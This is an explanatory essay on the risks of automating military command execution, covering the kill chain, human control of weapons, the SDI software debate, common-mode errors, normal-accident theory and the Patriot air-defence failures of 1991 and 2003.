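# Automated execution of military commands: the risks of relying on it and whether the trend can be stopped

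## What does it mean to automate the execution of a military command?

Automated execution of a military command means that a machine carries out an order, or a step of an order, without a person deciding at that step. Armed forces have long relied on simple forms of it, such as naval mines and ships' guns that shoot at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. Because of advances in artificial intelligence, machines can now take over more steps, including sorting surveillance images, proposing targets and steering a weapon through the last seconds of an attack.

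A machine may carry out an order even when the order, the data behind it or the machine itself is wrong. A gun crew ordered to fire on a column of trucks can hold fire if they see that the trucks are ambulances. An automatic gun will fire unless someone anticipated ambulances and wrote a test that correctly identifies them. Soldiers also make mistakes, and many have carried out orders they should have refused, so this comparison alone doesn't show that automation is worse, but automation does remove a chance for someone to notice a mistake.

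In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) observed that armed forces automate partly to keep ground troops out of the fighting, at least in the initial phases of a conflict. They considered the trend impossible to halt and possibly dangerous, because armed forces that follow it are counting on "the supposed perfection of the automated execution of a command". They said little to defend this claim, since their main subject was whether senior leaders would use new technology to control every detail from afar. To test the claim, we first need to develop the argument and define some terms.

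### Giving an order and carrying it out

In Simonetti and Tripodi's description, commanders gather and analyse information, weigh their resources and make a plan before they issue an order, then supervise its execution and judge the results. Giving the order is an act of authority, while executing it means turning it into movements, aim points and shots. People who do this make many smaller decisions that nobody wrote down, and Western armies count on them to do so. Under mission command, a doctrine with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to work out how to reach it, because no commander can foresee everything they will meet.

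With automation, engineers make some of those smaller decisions when they write the software, perhaps years ahead, and the operator makes others by choosing when and where to switch the system on. Some decisions are never made because nobody anticipated the situation.

Simonetti and Tripodi use US Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect machines to speed up the other three steps while a person keeps control of deciding. But if machines have done the observing and sorting, they also influence the decision, because the person can hardly judge the situation more accurately than the information on the screen allows.

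### The kill chain

The US armed forces follow six steps to attack targets that come up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is colloquially called the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial reference guide. The steps below are from *JP 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of the US Department of Defense's targeting manual, and are accompanied by what a machine can do at each.

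- Find. Aircraft, radar receivers, special forces or other sensors detect something that might be a target. Staff keep examining it, pass it on for attack planning, discard it or put it on a no-strike list. Software can go through far more images and signals than analysts can and flag whatever resembles a target.
- Fix. Staff confirm what the thing is and where it is, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. A machine can merge readings from several sensors and match them against a stored profile.
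- Track. Sensors hold the target in view until the attack has had its effect. If they lose it, the fix step usually starts again, and possibly the find step too. Following a moving object is routine work for a machine. Establishing that an object it has picked up again is the same one is harder.
- Target. Here somebody approves the attack or refuses it. Staff first check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and choose a weapon, all of which can take a long time. Software can rank targets, match weapons to them, calculate the likely damage and compare the location with lists of protected sites.
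- Engage. Headquarters sends the order to the chosen unit, which has to receive and understand it before it fires. Identification continues during the attack in case the situation changes. A machine can time the shot, guide the weapon and, in some systems, pick the individual object to hit.
- Assess. Observers judge whether the weapon struck and what it did. Software can compare images from before and after. Commanders may authorise another attack after a confirmed miss, so a misreading at this step can lead to a second strike.

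These steps can overlap. When one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, US doctrine lets its crew find and fix a target almost at once, with a much shorter approval process.

Errors in early steps also carry into later ones. If the target is misidentified at the fix step, the identification looks like an established fact by the time it reaches the approving officer. A weapon that then flies precisely to the coordinates has executed the order correctly, even though the target is wrong. Much of the dispute over the accuracy of automated weapons concerns only the fifth step, and accuracy at that step does not protect against a mistake in the first three.

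### Where the person stands

The usual way to describe human control comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whose definitions Simonetti and Tripodi adopt. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one can step in.

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. This formally keeps a human in the loop, but how much the human adds depends on avoiding two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, when the available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. For example, a radar operator might dismiss a blip because no alarm has sounded. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's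 advice when it is right. Warning an operator against one of these mistakes may well lead them to make the other.

A commander can also decide before a crisis, by giving a subordinate or a machine authority to act on stated conditions. This is called pre-delegation. US doctrine comes close to it for time-sensitive targets, which are highly dangerous or about to slip away. The Department of Defense advises doing as much coordination and decision-making as possible in advance, and giving authority to whichever command post has the best information. A subordinate with pre-delegated authority can still notice that the conditions no longer make sense, whereas software applies them as written.

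Military systems automate commands to different degrees. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, normally fires under an operator's direct control, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A missile defence battery such as Patriot, which covers a far larger area, similarly lets its crew either approve each launch or allow the system to fire unless they object. A decision-support system such as the US military's Maven targeting platform proposes targets for people to approve. An automatic retaliation system, for which the Soviet Perimeter is the usual model, is close to full automation, because leaders would activate it beforehand so that a nuclear counterstrike could still happen if they were killed.

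Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, would prefer to drop terms like "human in the loop" except for nuclear weapons. He thinks they suggest that people continuously supervise a weapon, which was never true of ordinary weapons. People exercise judgement beforehand, when a commander authorises force and an operator launches the weapon. He would treat a missile with an AI-enabled seeker the same way, even though nobody could overrule it in flight.

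Horowitz is right about ordinary missiles, but the analogy weakens as what the weapon encounters differs more from what the person knew at launch. Someone who fires a missile on a one-minute flight towards a known formation can expect few surprises. Many more are possible when an aircraft patrols with standing permission to attack enemy bombers, which is one of the harder cases Horowitz raises. He also grants that such weapons are best suited to "cleaner" battlefields, and that an autonomous tank would probably need heavy human oversight and a narrower set of missions.

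Pentagon planners still use the loop vocabulary, and they expect AI to start initiating actions that humans now initiate. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the targeting manual that officials approved in April 2026 but did not release. The revision describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Scharre's terms, humans would move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was describing present systems and the quoted passage concerns future ones.

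### "Automated" and "autonomous"

In everyday use, "automated" suggests fixed rules and "autonomous" suggests that the machine has some latitude. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wrote in 2019 that there is "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems", a statement repeated in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The difference is one of degree. A mine responds to a single condition, such as pressure or contact. Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area searching for radars, compares the signals it detects with a library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. Both apply force when a sensor reading fits a profile that someone set beforehand.

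The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons in a way that includes both, as well as close-in guns like Phalanx. The definition covers any weapon, with or without AI, that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. It excludes decision-support systems, however much they influence what people attack.

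Governments have found it hard to agree on which tasks define an autonomous weapon. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by government experts who meet under a UN weapons convention, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The experts dropped "identify" in May 2025 and put it back in December. In November 2026 the convention's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

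In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that identification and selection are each a series of tasks, which people and machines share even in a fully autonomous weapon. He thinks the dispute over verbs overlooks this. With Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble the library of signals and set how close a match must be. The munition then gathers signals, assesses the match, singles out one emitter and breaks off if that radar stops transmitting. Sari would ask which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine.

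To judge risk, it is more useful to ask which decisions people no longer make than whether a system is labelled "autonomous". A gun that fires by itself fits that label, but if it fires only at fast objects approaching a warship in an empty sea, it may be safer than a non-autonomous system that gives an officer a list of targets to approve faster than anyone could check it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) makes the related point that AI already automates or advises on parts of the kill chain before and after a weapon fires, which definitions limited to the weapon do not cover. Even at the weapon, it can be hard to tell which decisions a person made. Tan imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt single tanks across the area, it is unclear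 whether a person chose those targets.

### The critics' argument

With these terms in hand, the case against relying on automated execution comes to five premises.

1. Automated execution is fast, and hard to recall once it has begun.
2. Errors will occur, whether in the order, the data or the machine.
3. People will often be unable to correct those errors in time.
4. Reliance on automated execution is therefore safe only if errors are nearly absent.
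5. At the start of a war, armed forces have the least assurance that errors are nearly absent.

If all five hold, the opening of a war, when speed matters most, is also when reliance is least safe.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are factual claims that evidence could overturn. The first is true of many weapons, but it depends partly on their design; Harpy, for example, can break off an attack. The first premise is also true of an ordinary artillery shell, so automation makes matters worse mainly where it removes a decision that used to come before the shot. Hardly anyone disputes the second. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure.

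The third premise is the most open to challenge. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. If those operators usually catch the errors, the argument fails at this premise. But the right to intervene is of little use to an operator who has only a few seconds and sees only what the machine displays. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on how closely peacetime tests resemble the first days of fighting.

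Premise 4, unlike the others, contains a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose that a force carries out *n* automated engagements, that a share *p* of them are mistaken, and that people stop a share *c* of the mistakes. Then *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) mistaken attacks go through. With 1,000 engagements, an error rate of 1 per cent and half the errors caught, that is five mistaken attacks. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that *p* is above zero and premise 3 to the claim that *c* is often low, but neither establishes that five is too many. Even one mistaken nuclear launch would be too many, but for other attacks the answer depends on whether the mistakes waste interceptors or shoot down airliners, on what the enemy would have done if the force had held its fire, and on how many mistakes human crews would have made in the same engagements.

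The US Department of Defense openly accepts some such number. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applied a stricter threshold when he declined to supply models for fully autonomous weapons. Transformer quotes him as saying that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough", though he allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He and the Pentagon can agree that errors will happen and still disagree about premise 4. Any threshold also needs a value of *p* to compare it with, and the value engineers measure in peacetime trials may not hold at the start of a war.

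## Does relying on automated execution assume that the automation is perfect?

In the 1980s computer scientists publicly debated this problem because the United States was planning a missile defence that could be fully tested only in a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan had asked scientists in March 1983 for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored using satellites and ground-based rockets to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight. Software would have to detect the attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and judge whether each shot had worked, with little chance for a person to step in.

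Both sides in that argument expected the software to contain errors. They disagreed about whether anyone could have good grounds for trusting it anyway.

### Parnas's case against the SDI software

David Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research in general. In June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising the SDI office on computing and submitted eight short essays explaining why.

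*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contrasts software with older kinds of engineering. In a machine described by continuous mathematics, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can work out how it will behave between the points they have tested. In software, one changed digit can send the program down a different path, and there are far too many paths to test them all. According to *SDI* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, testing every sum that an eight-digit calculator can add would take about 1.3 billion years at one trial a second.

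Programmers produce useful software anyway, by trial and error. They test a program, release it once new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy the managers, and fix the rest as users run into them. Parnas had seen this in the armed forces too, where helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

SDI would have prevented this process. Engineers could not have tested the system under realistic conditions without a large nuclear attack. They also could not have known those conditions in advance. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about the targets to decide, for example, how often to take a reading and which signals to discard as noise. The Soviet Union could have invalidated those assumptions by changing its warheads and decoys on the day of battle. Nobody could have predicted which sensors, computers and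 radio links would survive the first hits. The war would have ended before a programmer could find a fault, let alone fix it.

Designers often respond to such worries by adding backup systems. Parnas had seen these work only when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

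He did not expect artificial intelligence or mathematical proof to solve the problem. The AI programs he distrusted most copied rules of thumb from human experts, and he doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Every program he had seen proved correct was well under 500 lines long. AI systems now learn from data, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct. But a proof only establishes that a program meets its specification. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for decoys that the enemy had not yet revealed, and data from past tests would not include them.

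Parnas concluded that the United States would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", but he did not claim to know that the system would fail. In a later letter, which the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, he dismissed error counts as a diversion. He cared about whether engineers could find all the serious errors before the first use, and whether they could ever be confident that they had.

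### How the programme's defenders replied

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, conceded in its December 1985 report, *Summer Study 1985*, that the software "will contain errors", as all software of useful complexity does. The group wanted a design that kept errors few and tolerated those that remained.

The group favoured loose coordination, in which each battle group could fight with local information. Engineers could then test a small part of the system and infer how the whole would perform. Contractors had proposed systems in which sensors and weapons depended on a shared picture of the whole battle, and the group thought nobody could adequately test these. It estimated that tight coordination, for example to stop two satellites from shooting at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment later noted that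 the analysis behind a similar figure from the group was not available.

The group also pointed out that American planners trusted their missiles even though nobody can hold a full-scale test of a nuclear strike. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same share to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction doesn't generally cause another's. If the enemy found a way to defeat one type of weapon, the other types would remain.

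Other supporters were more optimistic. Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the software with existing methods. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in a draft note, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that "no law of computer science" prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas's doubts concerned what engineers could establish in practice before the first battle. In *Star Wars Software* (1986), Cohen and Seitz, two members of the Eastport group, complained that Parnas and another critic were responding to their own concerns rather than to the group's report.

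The Office of Technology Assessment mostly sided with Parnas. It found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, meaning that it would perform at a tenth of the expected level or less. A defence built to stop 10,000 warheads would then stop at most 1,000. The telephone network, which supporters had compared with SDI, had become dependable through years of heavy use and repair, in a predictable environment where a failure did little harm. The closest military precedent, an earlier missile defence called Safeguard, had been tested against only one or two missiles at a time. SDI officials replied that adequate tests would be possible, and that the armed forces had fielded the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without testing either one completely. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a reply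 from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejected the finding about software as incorrect, along with the claim that Soviet jamming could easily disrupt the system's communications.

The Eastport group was probably right that a looser design would be safer, but its comparison with missiles is less convincing. Two missiles seldom break down for the same reason at the same moment, but two battle groups that run the same program can. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that replacing a failed mechanical part with a fresh copy usually solves the problem, whereas a copy of faulty software will fail in the same way under the same conditions. Loose coordination could keep a crash in one battle group from spreading to the next, but all the groups could still mistake the same new decoy for a warhead.

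The United States never built the system, so the dispute was never settled in battle. Golden Dome, the current American plan for a missile shield, has reopened it.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Arithmetic helps explain why shared faults matter so much. Suppose a force executes 1,000 automated commands, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. On average there will be one error. The chance of no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of more than five is about 1 in 1,700. A commander can plan for such errors, much as artillery officers plan for dud shells.

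Now suppose that errors come only from a shared fault, such as a wrong entry in a database that every weapon uses. Call one full use of the system, such as the first day of a war, a run. If the fault ruins all 1,000 commands in one of every 1,000 runs on average, and the other 999 runs have no errors, the average is still one error per run.

Testers would struggle to notice this. If they carry out 100 full runs, the chance that they see nothing wrong is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the errors were independent, the same 100 runs would produce about 100 errors, and the testers would almost certainly notice some of them.

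A common-mode error is a single fault that makes several supposedly separate systems or checks fail together. Scharre (2016) gives a military example in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, the onboard computers of all eight shut down. They all had the same fault, so the extra aircraft provided no backup. Scharre also describes the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut the mains power and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. The designers had prepared for earthquakes, floods and power cuts, but not for one event that caused all three on this scale.

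Running different software on each backup can help, because the backups then no longer share every fault, but it also adds complications. The space shuttle carried four computers with identical programs, which voted on critical calculations, and a fifth with a different program in case the four failed together. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the fifth once failed to synchronise with the others 20 minutes before a planned launch, and NASA had to postpone the flight.

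Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many trials are needed to show that a failure rate is low. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 per cent after about 3/*p* trials, so that many trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or roughly 4,700 if one does.

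For a shared fault, each full mock war counts as only one trial, however many commands it contains. The 100 flawless runs above cover 100,000 commands, but they show only that the shared fault occurs in fewer than about 3 per cent of runs. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers would need 3,000 flawless runs. They would also have to start again after any software change that might affect the result, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

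All of this assumes the trials resemble the war. Even 3,000 flawless runs are no evidence against a fault that appears only when an enemy does something the testers never thought of. This was Parnas's main point, and more testing of the same kind does not address it.

### When a risk of error is worth taking

Suppose that a force can either let a machine execute a command at once or have a person check it first. Five quantities bear on the choice:

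- *e*, the chance that a command is wrong
- *k*, the share of wrong commands that the person would catch
- *C*, the cost of executing a wrong command
- *q*, the chance that the delay from checking matters
- *D*, the cost of the delay if it does matter

On average, the check prevents *e* × *k* × *C* in harm and causes *q* × *D* in harm. The force should automate when *e* × *k* × *C* is less than *q* × *D*. Wrong commands that the person would have missed do the same damage with or without the check, so they don't affect the comparison.

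The two cases below use invented figures, with costs in multiples of the price of one interceptor. In the first, a battery defends a town against rockets, and a wrong command wastes an interceptor on debris. In the second, software proposes a missile strike on an enemy headquarters, and a wrong command destroys a building full of civilians.

| Invented figures | Rocket interception | Strike on a headquarters |
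|---|---|---|
| *e* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *k* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *C* | 1 | 10,000 |
| *q* | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| *D* | 100 | 100 |
| *e* × *k* × *C* | 0.005 | 50 |
| *q* × *D* | 80 | 5 |
| Better choice | Automate | Have a person check |

Suppose a machine is equally reliable at intercepting a rocket and at striking a headquarters. Automation is clearly the better choice for the interception, because a mistake does little harm and a delay will probably let the rocket land. The case for automating the strike is weaker, because the headquarters will probably still be there in 20 minutes and nobody can undo the strike.

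The claim that relying on automated execution assumes perfection is therefore false as stated. A battery commander can sensibly automate interception while expecting one launch in every hundred to be a mistake. But automating rocket interception may no longer be sensible if airliners use the same airspace. Suppose that shooting down an airliner is as bad as losing 100,000 interceptors. Then a person should check each launch, despite the delay, if more than about one in six wrong launches hits an airliner.

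Rearranging the rule shows that a force should go without a check only if the error rate *e* is below (*q* × *D*) / (*k* × *C*). For the strike on the headquarters, this limit is 1 in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 failure-free trials to demonstrate. If a mistaken strike could start a war, and *C* is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000 and the number of trials rises to 300,000. The critics' premise is almost literally true for a nuclear launch, because hardly any delay could do enough harm to balance *C*.

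For the same reason, commands that are harder to reverse need more reliable execution. If operators can divert a missile in flight and would do so in nine out of ten mistaken launches, the expected harm from each mistaken launch falls to a tenth, and the force can tolerate ten times as many of them. An army that can't make its software more accurate may still be able to reduce the harm from mistakes by making its commands easier to recall.

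A careless supervisor has a low *k*, which makes automation look better under the rule, but a low *k* means that the check is worthless and that the force should improve it or reconsider the attack. The rule also doesn't compare either option with holding fire. And it needs a value for *e*, which Parnas thought nobody could supply. Even without that value, it is useful to work out how low *e* would have to be and whether any test could show that it is that low.

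*C* also needs care, because it has to include everything that goes wrong before someone stops the machine. Scharre calls this damage potential. It depends on the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long people take to intervene. He compares weapons that could use the same sensor to find enemy radars, and so could make the same mistake. HARM, an American missile, flies for under five minutes towards a known or likely radar. Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A hypothetical drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all.

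Scharre then adds up the damage across all weapons of the same type, since a flaw in one is probably present in the others. Failures that happen all at once can do more harm than the same number spread over time. A city can cope with wasting one interceptor a day for 1,000 days, but wasting 1,000 in one night may leave it with none the next morning.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

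In the calculations so far, an error has meant a single wrong command. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents that no single error explains. According to his theory of normal accidents, a system will sooner or later have a serious accident if it is both complex, so that its parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

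His main example, which Scharre retells, was the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A pressure valve then opened correctly but failed to close, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, and several of the machines involved were safety devices.

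If Perrow is right, adding safeguards can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, he saw three options: accept the risk, shut the system down or redesign it radically.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, noticed that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with remarkably few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which they called high-reliability organisations. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, have people check each other's work and treat small mistakes as warnings. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever understands the problem. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

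The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley school, since the United States had spent heavily on nuclear safety and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. In the archives he found a long series of close calls, and evidence that officers had reasons to play them down instead of learning from them.

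In one of these cases, the Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if headquarters lost contact with it. In 1968 such a bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost the radar and the aircraft together, just as it would in a Soviet attack. The check that the Air Force had added could therefore fail at the same time as the radar it was checking. Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the Berkeley school, though he had expected the opposite.

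The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence for the optimists than it seems. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons for nearly 80 years. If each year counts as one trial, the rule of three shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the annual risk has been below about 4 per cent.

Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable doesn't help armed forces much, though, because any event with a chance above zero becomes almost certain over a long enough period. They need to know how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be. Airlines also run complex and tightly coupled machines, and they have made fatal crashes very rare. Perrow's theory is more useful as a warning that engineers will tend to underestimate *e* if accidents come from combinations that nobody foresaw.

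Automation also removes some of what the Berkeley researchers thought made organisations reliable. They attributed the safety of the aircraft carriers they studied to having many people who watched the same deck, practised the same task thousands of times and could halt operations. An automated weapon can repeat a routine task more consistently than any crew, but when software fires by itself, no junior sailor is there to notice that something looks odd. A force also cannot practise the opening of a war thousands of times against the enemy it will actually face.

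### People make mistakes too

One objection is that critics of automation compare machines with an ideal soldier, when real soldiers get tired and frightened and shoot at their own side. Scharre accepts that a machine may do better than people under normal conditions, and notes that human drivers kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the crew it replaces, a force that keeps the crew may be choosing to kill more people.

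Scharre answers that human mistakes vary. One gunner may misread a signal, but thousands of gunners are very unlikely to misread it in the same way at the same time. Human errors are closer to independent than those of a fleet running identical software, where one fault can affect every machine. Machines could therefore make fewer errors than people on average and still carry a greater risk of disaster.

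He is right about perception and reflexes, but people also share faults. A wrong map or a false intelligence report can mislead a whole army, and soldiers with the same training tend to make the same assumptions. A hundred officers looking at the same faulty display are not much more independent than a hundred copies of a program. Human variety helps most when people can observe the target independently and have the authority to act on their doubts.

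People also sometimes stop a correct command, a mistake the decision rule leaves out. If the officer who checks strikes on headquarters wrongly blocks one correct strike in 20, and each blocked strike means a loss of 100, the average loss with checking rises from 5 to about 10. That is still far below 50, so the check remains worthwhile. It might not be if the mistakes it prevents were less harmful or the officer were more hesitant.

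A fair comparison would test a crew alone, a machine alone, and a crew working with a machine in the same situations, with the same sensor data and time to decide. It would count missed threats as well as wrong attacks, weigh each by the harm done, and record whether the errors occurred singly or in clusters. Some of the situations would have to be new to the crew and to the software's designers, and an opposing team would have to try to deceive both the crew and the software.

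The comparison also needs the right denominator. An air-defence battery may watch thousands of aircraft for every one it fires at, so a few mistakes can mean a high error rate per shot but a tiny one per aircraft watched, as happened with American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003.

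## How have automated air defences failed?

Apart from mines, air defence has the longest record of automated engagement, because an incoming missile may leave a crew less than a minute to respond. Its accidents are well documented because the people who died were civilians or on the crew's own side, so governments had to investigate and publish at least part of their findings.

### Dhahran, 1991: a battery that did not fire

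On 25 February 1991, late in the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed only what the radar found in the range gate, a box around that point, and counted an object that appeared there as a confirmed Scud. An error in the time put the box in the wrong place.

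The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer, a 1970s design, could work with only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error grows to about 0.34 seconds. In that time a Scud travels nearly 700 metres, at the speed of roughly 2,000 metres a second implied by GAO's figures.

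| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, Patriot's range gate, the area where the radar looked for its target, had shifted by 50 per cent, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

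The Army already knew about the drift. On 11 February it received data from Israeli crews, who had attached recorders to their Patriots and found a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. American commanders had declined to use recorders for fear that they would shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, and did not work out when the error would make the system useless, although simple arithmetic put the shift at 50 per cent after 20 hours. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. GAO found that it reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

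Engineers had designed Patriot for Europe, where it would shoot at aircraft and move on after a few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and ran for days, so a rounding error that would have been harmless over a few hours became lethal. A supervisor who relied on the system to present targets could hardly have corrected the error in the moment, because the system presented no target to approve or veto.

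Even with a correct clock, Patriot might not have saved the barracks. Congressional and independent analyses after the war concluded that Patriot may have missed every Scud it targeted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

### Iraq, 2003: crews trained to trust the system

The Army nevertheless came out of the 1991 war with great faith in Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, the missile defence of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and it is easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies in which Hawley took part suggested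 that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

People cannot work through the steps of intercepting a ballistic missile fast enough. After 1991 the Army relied on the automatic mode while cutting crews' training and assigning less experienced soldiers to them. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the known pitfalls of automated control, but it had no effect.

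In March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning from a mission when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report wrote that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules.

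Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired on the battery, causing no casualties.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 and guided the interceptor into it, killing the pilot.

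An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Commanders had put a person between the software and the launch as an added check, but they did not realise that in automatic mode this person's order to get ready was in effect an order to fire.

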